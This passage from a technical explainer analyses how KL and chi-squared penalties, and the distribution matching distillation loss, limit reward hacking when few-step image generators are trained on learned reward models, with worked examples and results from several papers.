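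When the teacher is equally likely to produce two images, the logarithm of the ratio of their teacher probabilities is zero, so the student's preference between them depends only on the reward. Any error in the reward then directly affects that preference. For example, HPS gave the damaged picture of a handbag and toaster 0.290 and the clean one 0.227. If a teacher were equally likely to produce both, a perfectly trained student with λ = 0.02 would produce the damaged one 23 times as often. A larger λ would weaken this preference, but no choice of λ would reverse it.

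The penalty also holds back good images. GX-Chen, Prakash et al. (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two images have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as the teacher's, whatever the value of λ. He et al. treat this as a failure when the teacher rates a good image as improbable, so they periodically reset the reference model to the current generator.

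### An example with three kinds of image

In an example with invented numbers, a teacher produces good images 89.9% of the time, over-saturated images 10% of the time, and images with a visible grid pattern 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these in reverse order of quality, so the grid pattern gets the highest reward.

| Kind of image | Teacher's share | Reward | Student's share at λ = 0.02 | Student's share at λ = 0.01 |
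|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 89.9% | 0.28 | 73% | 19% |
| Over-saturated | 10% | 0.30 | 22% | 16% |
| Grid artifact | 0.1% | 0.36 | 4% | 65% |

At λ = 0.02, the exponential factor multiplies the weight of a grid image by e⁴, or about 55, relative to a sound one. Grid images start at one in a thousand, so they remain uncommon. At λ = 0.01, the factor is e⁸, or almost 3,000, and most of the student's images have grids. Grid images and sound images are equally common at λ ≈ 0.0118, where the reward gap of 0.08 equals λ times the log of 899.

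The change is abrupt because λ appears inside an exponent. A developer who halved the penalty to speed up learning would see the average reward rise from 0.288 to 0.335, which would look like a great success. Over-saturation, by contrast, more than doubles even under the stronger penalty. Its reward advantage is only 0.02, but the teacher already produced it fairly often. This kind of penalty is therefore better at excluding bizarre images than at stopping the teacher's existing faults from becoming more common.

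The penalty's effect depends only on the reward gap divided by its weight λ, so values of λ can't be compared between rewards on different scales. A λ that is strict for HPSv2.1 may have almost no effect for PickScore, whose scores are much larger.

A sufficiently small divergence protects against faults regardless of the reward. By Pinsker's inequality, the student's share of any kind of image differs from the teacher's by at most √(KL/2). If the KL is 0.02, a fault found in 0.1% of the teacher's images can affect at most 10.1% of the student's, however high its reward. In the example, the KL is about 0.2 at λ = 0.02, so the limit is 32 percentage points. At λ = 0.01 the KL is about 4, and the limit is above 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out.

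### Students that cannot reach the optimum

These calculations assume a student that can represent p* exactly. A generator with one to four steps may be unable to. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the consequences for language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards. The expansion of KL(q ‖ p*) above gives a simple rule for choosing between two imperfect students. Training should favour the one with the higher average reward whenever

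reward advantage > λ · (its KL from the teacher − the other student's KL from the teacher)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one student imitates the teacher's full range with a KL of 0.5, while another produces a narrow set of images with a KL of 3 and an average reward 0.03 higher. At λ = 0.02 the second student would need a reward advantage of 0.05 to offset its higher KL, so training should favour the first. At λ = 0.01 it needs only 0.025, so training should favour the second. As λ shrinks, any fixed reward advantage eventually outweighs any fixed difference in KL. The paper describes the resulting collapse as a qualitative prediction, and experiments are needed to show whether it affects few-step image generators.

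### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The normaliser Z is the teacher's average of exp(R̃/λ). If the reward has a heavy tail, Z is infinite for every λ, so the reward-tilted distribution doesn't exist. A heavy tail means that P(R̃ > z) falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold z increases, so e^(sz)·P(R̃ > z) grows without limit for every s > 0.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the training reward as true quality plus an error, R̃ = R + e. They prove that if the reference model's outputs have heavy-tailed rewards, then for any target reward and any limit on KL from the reference model, however small, some policy achieves an average reward above the target while keeping its KL below the limit.

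The proof constructs such a policy by leaving the probabilities of most outputs nearly unchanged and raising the probability of rewards above a high threshold z to c/z. Those rewards all exceed z, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL is roughly (c/z)·log(1/P(R̃ > z)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than z, so the KL shrinks towards zero as z increases. The following invented figures compare a heavy tail with an exponential one for c = 10.

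| Threshold z | Outputs above it in the new policy | KL if P(R̃ > z) = 1/z³ | KL if P(R̃ > z) = e^(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty for the same gain falls almost to zero as the outputs that produce it become rarer and more extreme. With the exponential tail, it stays at about 10 wherever the threshold is.

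If the error causes the heavy tail and true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL can have an enormous reward but almost the same average quality as the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition, this would usually be wasted optimisation rather than reward hacking, because quality hardly falls. The result also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow.

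If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty provably raises true quality without limit. The penalized optimum reweights the teacher's distribution by exp((R + e)/λ), where R is quality, e is error and λ is the strength of the penalty. Independence matters because this weight equals exp(R/λ)·exp(e/λ), so it favors quality as strongly as it would if the reward had no error.

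Weaker conditions are not enough, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. Quality is normally distributed, and the reward's error averages zero at every quality level. The error is large for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality and zero for all others. Selecting for ever higher rewards then finds mostly ordinary outputs whose errors happen to raise their reward, and the average quality of the selected outputs never rises more than about one standard deviation above the original average.

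#### Tails and independence in image rewards

Many image rewards can't have a heavy tail because they have a ceiling. The counting and lettering rules can't exceed 1, and a rating on a five-point scale can't exceed 5. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are based on the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the image and the prompt, which also has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If a reward network's output is unrestricted, the risk in practice depends on how its rewards behave over the range that training can reach.

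Their measurements cover only language reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence.

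A ceiling on the reward doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking, though. Every reward in the three-way example was below 0.4, and the student's images still filled up with grid artifacts.

The assumption that a reward's error is independent of quality is much harder to defend for images. Reward models for images make systematic errors, such as the bias of HPS towards strong colour. Raising such a reward therefore changes quality as well as error, and sometimes makes quality worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same problem causes over-optimisation in language models, which occurs even though the rewards they tested seem light-tailed. Their reassuring result is thus a poor guide to image training, and their alarming one probably doesn't apply to the most common rewards.

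### A guarantee from a chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues replace independence with the weaker condition from their definition of reward hacking, a positive correlation between training reward and true reward over the reference policy's outputs. They also use a different divergence, chi-squared:

χ²(q ‖ p) = average over the student's samples of ( q(x)/p(x) − 1 )

Let r be the correlation, let σ_R and σ_R̃ be the standard deviations of the true and training rewards under the teacher, and let ΔR and ΔR̃ be the student's average gains over the teacher. Applied to one prompt, the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues is

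ΔR/σ_R ≥ (1/r)·( ΔR̃/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²(q ‖ p)) )

Whenever the right-hand side is positive, true quality has risen. With r = 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6, so a student with χ² = 1 must gain more than 0.6 standard deviations of training reward before the theorem guarantees an improvement in true quality. If it gains 0.9, true quality has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. At χ² = 4, the threshold doubles to 1.2.

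The proof rescales the training reward and true quality to mean 0 and variance 1 under the teacher, then splits the training reward into a part proportional to true quality and a remainder with variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the remainder's average can rise when the distribution moves from p to q, and this limit is the square root in the formula. Any gain in training reward beyond the limit must come from true quality.

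This also gives a training objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus λ·√χ², where λ = σ_R̃·√(1 − r²). The penalty weight λ is smaller when the reward is more accurate, falling from 0.8 standard deviations of R̃ at r = 0.6 to 0.31 at r = 0.95.

The theorem gives a way to avoid reward hacking but doesn't guarantee improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which a better policy exists but no permitted policy makes the right-hand side positive, so the objective gives no reason to leave the starting policy.

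#### Chi-squared compared with KL

KL depends on the logarithm of q/p, whereas chi-squared depends on the ratio itself and so grows much faster for images to which the teacher assigns low probability. In the three-way example, lowering λ from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the student's KL from 0.2 to 4 and its chi-squared divergence from 2 to 416. Grid artifacts account for nearly all of the 416.

With a chi-squared penalty, the best student's density is the teacher's multiplied by a factor that grows linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially as with a KL penalty. If the chi-squared penalty in the example is set to give the same average reward (0.288) as the KL penalty at λ = 0.02, grid artifacts fall from 4% to 1%, but over-saturated images rise from 22% to 35%. The chi-squared penalty is stricter on rare faults, so more of the student's reward comes from common ones.

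In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) also favour chi-squared, based on how much preference data a method needs. They study language models trained on labelled pairs of outputs from the reference model. The average of q/p over a policy's own outputs, which equals 1 + χ², measures how well those pairs cover the policy's outputs. With their chi-squared method, the data needed to compete with a given policy depends only on how well that policy is covered. Other methods may need data that covers every policy training could reach, including those that exploit errors in the reward model. They conclude that KL is too weak to prevent over-optimisation.

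The experimental advantage of chi-squared is smaller than the theory might lead one to expect. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 (standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.07 across five runs). Adding either penalty therefore made far more difference than switching from one to the other. The results are for the penalty weight that gave each method its highest true reward, which a developer would not normally be able to measure.

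#### Finished images and individual steps

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem requires a penalty on changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They prove that a penalty on its choices within each situation can't provide a general guarantee. In one of their simulations, the policy sets insulin doses for diabetes patients, and its training reward includes the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses look harmless one at a time but gradually move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. With a chi-squared penalty on individual doses, the trained policy scored −74.8, no better than the starting policy's −72.6. With the penalty on visited situations, it scored −47.6.

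The difference disappears when the task has only one action. Image generation is such a task if we count the whole picture as the action, but not if we count each denoising step as one. In the first case, the relevant distribution is that of finished pictures. A loss that compares the student's and teacher's output distributions is therefore closer to the theorem's setting than a penalty on each step, although distribution matching uses reverse KL and the theorem uses chi-squared.

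### Whether image rewards meet the correlation condition

A positive correlation with the true reward is a modest requirement, which a learned reward can meet by being accurate enough. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error equal to 20% of that variance ensures a correlation of at least 0.8.

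Accuracy "on the reference policy's outputs" is hard to confirm for image rewards. Common reward models were trained on images from older generators, and accuracy on those doesn't establish accuracy on a strong new teacher's images. Accuracy on a fixed set of images also doesn't ensure a good result after training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best available. This happens mainly because optimisation moves the policy away from that data, and a sufficiently low error rules it out.

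The correlation should also hold among images generated from the same prompt. A reward model might correlate well with quality overall because it scores easy prompts high and difficult ones low, yet rank the images for each prompt badly. The student doesn't choose its prompts, so only the ranking within each prompt can guide it.

The three-way example fails the condition because its reward ranks the three kinds of image in the wrong order, which makes r negative. A real reward could favour grid artifacts just as strongly and still meet the condition. If it ranked the sound images well among themselves, they would dominate the correlation, and misjudging a fault found in one image per thousand would hardly lower it. A fairly high r therefore doesn't show that the reward model scores rare faults correctly. The theorem protects against rare faults through the chi-squared term, which becomes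 large when the student makes them common.

That term creates a practical problem for images. The theorem requires the student to produce only images the teacher could also produce, and in effect requires the two distributions to overlap closely. Suppose 100,000 independent numbers describe an image, and the student shifts each by one hundredth of a standard deviation, probably too little for anyone to see. The KL is then 5, but χ² is about 22,000. With r = 0.8, the training reward would have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

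A developer could instead measure the divergence on a few visible features, but the guarantee would then hold only if those features determined both the training reward and the true reward. KL is also affected, though less. At λ = 0.02, the invisible shift reduces the student's reward by 0.1, while the total penalty is about 0.004 for the student in the example where grid artifacts make up 4% of the output.

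## How distribution matching distillation works as a penalty

A reverse KL penalty on finished pictures compares each picture's probability under the student with its probability under the teacher. Nobody can compute either probability for a large image generator, but training needs only the direction in which to change the student's pictures so that the divergence falls, and two diffusion networks can estimate that direction. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023) used this estimate in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* to turn a many-step generator into a one-step generator. Their method, DMD, involved no reward model, but later projects adopted its loss as the penalty in reward training.

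### One round of training

DMD uses three networks, all of which start with the teacher's weights. The teacher stays frozen. The student turns random noise into a finished picture in a single pass. The third network, a tracking network that Yin and colleagues call the "fake" model, is an ordinary diffusion model that learns to denoise the student's pictures. It estimates the student's score, just as the teacher estimates its own.

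Each round has five steps:

1. The student makes a picture x from random noise z.
2. The training program picks a noise level t at random and mixes x with fresh noise to get xₜ.
3. The teacher and the tracking network each predict the clean picture behind xₜ.
4. The student's weights change so that x moves along the teacher's prediction minus the tracking network's prediction.
5. The tracking network trains on the student's latest pictures with the usual denoising regression.

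At a given noise level, the difference between the two predictions is proportional to the difference between the two scores. On the linear path between picture and noise, the factor is (1 − t)/t².

*Decoupled DMD* (2025), a paper from Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, shows how the matching loss corrects a fault. The researchers trained a student without this loss until its pictures had a fine checkerboard pattern, while a tracking network learned from those pictures without influencing the student. They then added noise to a faulty picture and compared the tracking network's prediction with the teacher's. The tracking network's prediction contained the checkerboard, because the student's pictures usually had one, but the teacher's did not. Subtracting the tracking network's prediction from the teacher's leaves a checkerboard with its sign reversed, so a step in that direction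 would cancel the pattern.

### The gradient of a reverse KL

Let G(z) be the picture that the student makes from noise z, and let p and q be the teacher's and student's distributions, as before. The reverse KL is

KL(q ‖ p) = average over z of [ log q(G(z)) − log p(G(z)) ]

A small change in the student's weights θ affects this average in two ways. It moves each picture, which changes both logarithms at a rate given by their scores. It also changes the density q at any fixed picture, but that effect averages to zero because the student's probabilities always add up to 1. Only the movement of the pictures is left:

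gradient = average over z of [ (s_q(x) − s_p(x)) · dG(z)/dθ ], with x = G(z)

Here s_q and s_p are the student's and teacher's scores. Training follows the negative gradient, so each picture moves along s_p − s_q, as in step 4.

A one-dimensional case shows why both scores matter. Suppose the teacher's samples follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and the student's follow N(m, 1). At a point x, the teacher's score is −x and the student's is −(x − m). Subtracting the student's score from the teacher's gives −m, so every sample moves by the same amount and the student's distribution slides towards the teacher's without changing shape. With the teacher's score alone, each sample would move by −x and all of them would pile up at 0. Yin and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in a toy experiment that used only the teacher's score.

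Distribution matching can use divergences other than reverse KL. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) develops a method for a family of divergences and cites earlier distillation methods that used forward KL. Projects that combine DMD with rewards mostly use reverse KL.

### Why the comparison uses noisy pictures

Although the aim is to compare finished pictures, step 2 adds noise to them first. A network's score is reliable only near its training examples, and an early student's pictures may be far from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's samples lie around 0 and the student's around 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two groups are then 100 standard deviations apart, and the teacher's score at 1 is unreliable. Mixing both half and half with noise puts their centres at 0 and 0.5 and widens their standard deviations to about 0.5. They are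 now one standard deviation apart, and both networks have had training examples throughout the region. The noise is also needed because diffusion networks learn scores only for noisy pictures.

DMD therefore minimises the divergence between the noisy versions, averaged over noise levels. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) writes the loss as

L = ∫ w(t) · KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ) dt

where w(t) is the weight given to each noise level. (*Decoupled DMD* prints the two distributions in the opposite order, which would make this a forward KL, but the gradient it uses is the reverse one.) If no reward is involved, the averaging does no harm in principle, because L reaches zero only when the student's distribution equals the teacher's.

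It is harder to decide which noise levels to favour. In *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with mostly heavy noise, where even a poor student's pictures overlap with the teacher's, and gradually move to an even spread of noise levels. They also add a small adapter to the teacher that temporarily pulls its distribution towards the student's. In *R_dm*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the score difference varies more from sample to sample under heavy noise, so its direction is less informative. These findings are compatible, because heavy noise gives both networks inputs like those they were trained on but hides most of the picture. It therefore suits the first stage of training better than the last.

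### Keeping the tracking network up to date

The tracking network begins as a copy of the teacher, so the score difference is zero at first, however bad the student's pictures are. The loss has an effect only once the tracking network has learned what the student produces. If the network later lags behind the student, that also distorts the loss. In the one-dimensional case, suppose a reward has moved the student's mean to 2 while the tracking network still reflects a mean of 1.5. The pull back towards the teacher is then 1.5 instead of 2. A reward that changes the student quickly could therefore weaken the penalty.

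Lag caused problems even without rewards. The first version of DMD had an extra regression loss that compared the student's picture with the one the teacher made from the same starting noise. On the ImageNet benchmark, removing this loss raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, from 2.62 to 5.61. Removing the matching loss instead raised FID to 9.21. But the regression loss tied the student to the teacher's particular way of turning noise into pictures, and it required a lot of computation. For the larger generator SDXL, preparing the teacher's pictures for 12 million prompts would have taken about 700 days on one A100 processor.

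Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024) dropped that loss in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, which introduced DMD2. At first, the average brightness of the student's pictures kept fluctuating. They attributed this to the tracking network lagging behind the student, and updated that network five times for every student update, which restored the original quality on ImageNet. *Flash-DMD* (2025) reports that one or two updates are enough with a more stable estimator. Huang and colleagues, whose reward-tilted method uses the same loss, add a term that makes the tracking network's predictions agree across neighbouring noise levels, so it needs fewer updates to follow the student.

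DMD2 also trained the student to fool a network that distinguishes its pictures from real ones. Yin and colleagues added this training to correct errors in the teacher's score that the student would otherwise inherit. When DMD2 serves as the penalty in reward training, it therefore pulls the student partly toward real photographs, and the formulas for a pure KL penalty don't describe the whole objective.

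The same paper extended the method to students with several steps. A four-step student alternates between predicting a clean picture and adding back less noise than before. During training, each step receives pictures from the student's own earlier steps, as it will in use, instead of real photographs with added noise.

### Adding a reward

Luo (2024) combined the two objectives in *Diff-Instruct++*, before the joint methods of 2025 and 2026. Luo started from the usual goal of maximising the average reward minus λ times a KL penalty, noted that the KL between finished pictures is hard to estimate, and replaced it with the average over noise levels. With a differentiable reward, each of the student's pictures then moves along

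∇R̃(x) + λ · [ average over t of w(t)·(s_p(xₜ) − s_q(xₜ)) ]

leaving aside a factor for how strongly xₜ depends on x.

Luo distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5 into one-step students, using ImageReward as the reward. Luo multiplied the first term by a reward weight, so a larger weight corresponds to a smaller λ.

| Reward weight | ImageReward (training reward) | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP score (match with prompt) |
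|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 5.26 | 30.64 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 5.44 | 30.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 5.78 | 30.30 |

The held-out aesthetic rating rose with the training reward, while the match with the prompt fell slightly. All three runs kept the matching loss, so we can't tell from them whether it prevented reward hacking. Luo reports that the trained students still made simple mistakes and suggests an imperfect reward and limited tuning as possible causes.

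Huang and colleagues reach the same kind of objective from their reward-tilted teacher p*. Taking the gradient of the decomposition given earlier removes the constant log Z and leaves a practical training rule:

∇KL(q ‖ p*) = ∇KL(q ‖ p) − (1/λ) · ∇(average reward)

Each term on the right can have its own estimator. The tracking network estimates the divergence. Huang and colleagues use a four-step student whose first three steps include random noise. For the reward, they use a policy gradient on those three steps and backpropagation through the last step, which is deterministic. They begin with distillation alone and add the reward once the student makes usable pictures.

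Jiang and colleagues also add the two losses, and they argue that the matching loss can replace the usual KL penalty. If a reward pushes the student away from the teacher's distribution, the score difference grows and pushes back. The student can still move away until the two forces balance, and in the one-dimensional case a strong enough reward can hold it at any distance from the teacher. The paper therefore overstates the effect when it describes this as projecting the reward's push strictly along the region that the teacher covers, because a projection would remove the outward part of the push however strong it was.

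In their first training stage, Jiang and colleagues use a different formula, which multiplies the matching loss for each picture by a factor that grows with its reward. They describe the target as a reward-tilted teacher, but training can still stop at the ordinary teacher. This is because a student that already matches the teacher has a score difference of zero everywhere, which stays zero when multiplied by the factor. The factor can affect which mismatches an imperfect student corrects first, but it doesn't create the tilted target that the sum of the losses has.

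Fan and colleagues treat the matching term itself as a reward. They argue that it protects against over-optimisation because training drives it towards zero, whereas training on HPS or a similar reward tries to raise that reward without limit. Training does drive the matching term towards zero when distillation is used alone, but in joint training the score difference doesn't reach zero, because at the optimum it has to cancel the reward's gradient. Its size at that point depends on λ and on the reward.

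### Where the student settles

The decomposition is exact for the KL between finished pictures, but the loss in use averages over noisy ones. The one-dimensional case shows that this can change the result. Let the teacher be N(0, 1), the student N(m, 1) and the reward a·x, so that larger values always earn more. The student's average reward is a·m and its KL from the teacher is m²/2. The exact objective is

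a·m − λ·m²/2

which is greatest at m = a/λ. The reward-tilted teacher is N(a/λ, 1), so the student reaches the stated target exactly.

Now mix both distributions with noise along the linear path. At noise level t the means are (1 − t)m and 0, and both variances are (1 − t)² + t². The divergence is

KLₜ = (m²/2) · (1 − t)² / [ (1 − t)² + t² ]

The fraction's values at t and at 1 − t add up to 1, so its average over all noise levels is one half. With equal weights, the loss is therefore m²/4, and the objective becomes

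a·m − λ·m²/4

which is greatest at m = 2a/λ. The student goes twice as far as the formula promises, and its true KL from the teacher is four times as large.

Doubling λ would correct this case, but the right correction depends on how much the teacher's samples vary. The table repeats the calculation for narrower distributions, with the student's standard deviation always equal to the teacher's.

| Standard deviation | Exact penalty: student's mean | Averaged penalty: student's mean | Ratio |
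|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a/λ | 2a/λ | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01·a/λ | 0.085·a/λ | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001·a/λ | 0.0067·a/λ | 67 |

The ratio grows because even a little noise hides a shift in a narrow distribution, so most noise levels contribute almost nothing to the penalty. Some features of pictures, such as overall brightness, have a wide distribution, while others, such as the finest texture, may have a much narrower one. An equal-weight average would then restrain changes in brightness fairly well but protect fine texture much less, and no single λ would suit both.

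The averaged loss also weakens the guarantee from Pinsker's inequality. An exact KL of 0.02 limits the rise in the rate of any fault to 10 percentage points, but in the last row of the table, an averaged loss of 0.02 corresponds to an exact KL of 1.3, which allows a rise of 82 points.

Real training doesn't use equal weights, so these ratios won't carry over directly. Yin and colleagues divide each update by the average difference between the student's picture and the teacher's cleaned-up version of it, which keeps updates similar in size at every noise level. On CIFAR-10 this gave an FID of 2.66, against 3.60 and 3.71 for two earlier weightings. But the divisor depends on the individual picture, so the update is generally no longer the gradient of any fixed average of KLs. The reward-tilted distribution, which is the optimum of the exact objective, is therefore only an approximate guide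 to where a DMD-style student will end up.

### Matching pictures or matching every step

The KL penalty in GRPO applies at each denoising step instead. If the trained and reference generators begin from the same kind of noise, these per-step divergences add up to the KL between whole denoising paths, from pure noise to finished picture. The chain rule splits this total in two:

KL between paths = KL between final pictures + average KL between the routes to the same picture

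The last term is never negative, so a limit on the path divergence also limits the divergence between final pictures, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a teacher and a student can each make only one picture, and it is the same picture. The teacher reaches it by route A 90% of the time and by route B 10% of the time, while the student has these shares reversed. The KL between final pictures is zero, but the KL between paths is 0.8·log 9, or about 1.8. A per-step penalty would penalize the student for this difference, even though no user could observe it.

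A student that takes fewer steps than its teacher can't match it step by step. If the teacher goes from noise to picture in 50 short steps and the student in four long ones, most of the teacher's intermediate pictures have no counterpart in the student. Running the teacher in four steps would give a poor reference, because its predictions are accurate only over short steps. A one-step student has no random intermediate steps, so a per-step KL has nothing to compare. A loss on the output distribution avoids these problems because, as Yin and colleagues point out in the DMD2 paper, it doesn't require the student to learn the teacher's paths from noise to picture.

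A developer could instead distil the student first and use the distilled student as the reference for a per-step penalty. Jiang and colleagues object that distillation loses some of the teacher's variety, which makes the distilled student a worse reference than the teacher.

The output loss used in distribution matching can only be estimated, because it relies on a tracking network that is always slightly out of date. A per-step KL is easy to calculate accurately from the two networks' predictions when each step adds a known amount of random noise. However, a per-step penalty is stricter than necessary, since what matters is the output distribution, which distribution matching targets directly.

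### Guidance inside the distillation loss

In practice, text-to-image distillation replaces the teacher's ordinary score for the prompt with one modified by classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the teacher's scores with and without the prompt. Yin and colleagues used guidance scales of 3 and 8 when they first distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5. They applied guidance to the teacher but not to the tracking network, so the loss no longer matched the student to the teacher's own distribution.

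*Decoupled DMD* separates the two effects. With guidance scale g, the direction of each update is

[ s_p(with prompt) − s_q(with prompt) ] + (g − 1) · [ s_p(with prompt) − s_p(without prompt) ]

The first bracket is the matching term from the derivation above. The second is a guidance term that depends only on the teacher and pushes every picture towards features the teacher associates with the prompt.

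Luo had already shown that this guidance term is equivalent to a reward, which is high when a noisy picture is much more probable with the prompt than without it. The guidance scale equals 1 + 1/λ, so a scale of 3 corresponds to λ = 1/2 and a scale of 8 to λ = 1/7. DMD with guidance is therefore a form of reward training even without a separate reward model. In Luo's runs with a reward weight of 100, raising the guidance scale from 1.5 to 4.5 improved the CLIP score from 30.33 to 31.00 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 5.44 to 5.30.

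#### Training with each term alone

*Decoupled DMD* compares training with guidance alone, with matching alone, and with both. Guidance alone quickly produced a capable few-step student whose pictures resembled those from training with both. Its pictures then became over-saturated and noisy, and training eventually collapsed. Matching alone made reasonable pictures in four steps, but they were clearly worse than those from guidance alone, both by eye and on ImageReward and HPSv2.1 over 1,000 prompts. With both terms, training stayed stable and gave the best pictures. The paper concludes that guidance drives the conversion to few-step generation, while matching acts mainly as a regulariser.

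The two automatic measures may exaggerate the gap between the single-term runs, since HPS gives higher scores to images with strong colour, which guidance tends to produce. The conclusion also applies only to text-to-image generators. On the simpler ImageNet and CIFAR-10 benchmarks, Yin and colleagues nearly matched the teacher's quality without relying on a guidance term.

Nobody has fully explained why guidance has this effect. The paper's hypothesis is that an ordinary generator has to determine the composition before the details, because many compositions fit the same prompt. Guidance consistently favours some compositions, so a student that has learned this bias can predict the composition and go straight to the details.

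#### Other ways to stabilise guidance

Distribution matching was the best of three stabilisers, but the other two could partly replace it. Guidance alone made the variance of the student's output grow steadily, so one alternative penalised any picture whose mean and variance differed from typical values for real images. In a four-step version of SDXL, this simple penalty prevented collapse, but the pictures were noticeably worse than with matching. The other alternative, an adversarial loss, also kept the variance down and removed some artifacts, but training still collapsed after about 4,000 updates.

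#### Which faults each noise level can correct

The two terms also work best at different noise levels. Guidance at high noise mainly changes composition and broad areas of colour, while at lower noise it adds edges and texture. In the later steps of a few-step student, the composition is already fixed, so more guidance at high noise only exaggerates it. The matching term can still be useful at high noise in these steps, because an earlier step may have left the colours too strong. The researchers tested this on four-step versions of Lumina-Image 2.0. In the table, "Lower levels" means noise levels below that of the picture entering the current step, and DPG-Bench measures how well pictures follow long prompts.

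| Guidance term | Matching term | DPG-Bench | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | Same level as guidance | 83.90 | 0.306 | 10.34 |
| All levels | All levels | 83.77 | 0.307 | 10.32 |
| Lower levels | Lower levels | 85.64 | 0.317 | 11.08 |
| Lower levels | All levels | 85.85 | 0.323 | 11.59 |
| Original model, 50 steps | | 87.20 | 0.302 | 9.62 |

Restricting both terms to some noise levels improved detail but left the colours over-saturated. Restoring the matching term to every noise level reduced the saturation. A matching penalty can therefore fail to correct a fault because training doesn't apply it at the noise levels where that fault is visible.

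Human ratings supported the last combination, though less decisively than the paper suggests. For 500 prompts, ten annotators ranked pictures from the three versions with separate noise levels. They ranked the last combination first 59.8% of the time, against 33.8% for the version with both terms restricted. But they also ranked it third more often, 15.8% against 3.0%. In a separate test, 15 annotators each looked at 200 pairs and chose the better model overall. All 15 chose the last combination in each of three comparisons. However, each model stayed in the same column, so the annotators could recognise it from one pair to the next.

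#### What this implies for learned rewards

The collapse under guidance alone resembles reward hacking. In both, a one-sided push first improves the pictures, then makes them over-saturated and full of artifacts. *Z-Image* draws this connection. It adopted the separate noise levels because standard DMD had made its student lose fine detail and shift colours, and then reasoned that a term able to stabilise guidance could also stabilise training on a learned reward.

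The analogy is imperfect because guidance comes from the teacher's own scores, at a strength fixed in advance, whereas a reward model is a separate network with its own errors. It may give high rewards to faults that the teacher already produces fairly often, which are the faults a KL penalty does least to prevent.

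## Training runs with and without the distillation loss

To test the distribution-matching loss directly, researchers would train two copies of the same partly trained student, one on a reward alone and the other on both the reward and the matching loss, then compare them on measures not used in either run. Jiang and colleagues come closest to this test with DMDR, a method they first posted in November 2025 and have since revised. Several other groups have combined distribution matching with rewards, but most of their comparisons include the matching loss in every run.

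### Why a distilled student makes a poor reference

The older approach was to distil a generator first and then train the student on rewards. The usual regularisers, such as GRPO's KL penalty or the original training loss that ReFL adds, keep the student near its distilled state. Jiang and colleagues object to using that state as the reference because it has already lost some of the teacher's variety.

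In an invented example, the teacher produces close-ups 80% of the time and wide views 20% of the time for some prompt, but distillation has cut the student's wide views to 0.1%. The reward favours wide views. With the teacher as reference, wide views become as common as close-ups in the reward-tilted distribution once their reward advantage reaches λ·log(80/20), or about 1.4λ. With the distilled student as reference, the advantage has to reach λ·log(99.9/0.1), or about 6.9λ.

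A penalty that refers to the teacher limits faults introduced by distillation more than one that refers to the student. Suppose a grid pattern appears in 0.1% of the teacher's pictures but in 5% of the distilled student's. To become as common as clean pictures, pictures with grids need a reward advantage of 6.9λ if the penalty refers to the teacher, but only 2.9λ if it refers to the student, where λ is the weight of the penalty. Jiang and colleagues also cite Hyper-SD, an earlier few-step model that had reward training after distillation. Its developers saw it drift quickly from its original domain.

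Joint training returns the teacher to the formula, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. The student still learns only from pictures it makes itself, so a kind of picture it never makes earns no reward and produces no score difference. Jiang and colleagues claim only that the reward can revive kinds of picture the student still makes occasionally, and they support this with a diagram rather than a measurement. Their jointly trained students still vary less than the teacher.

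### The two training stages of DMDR

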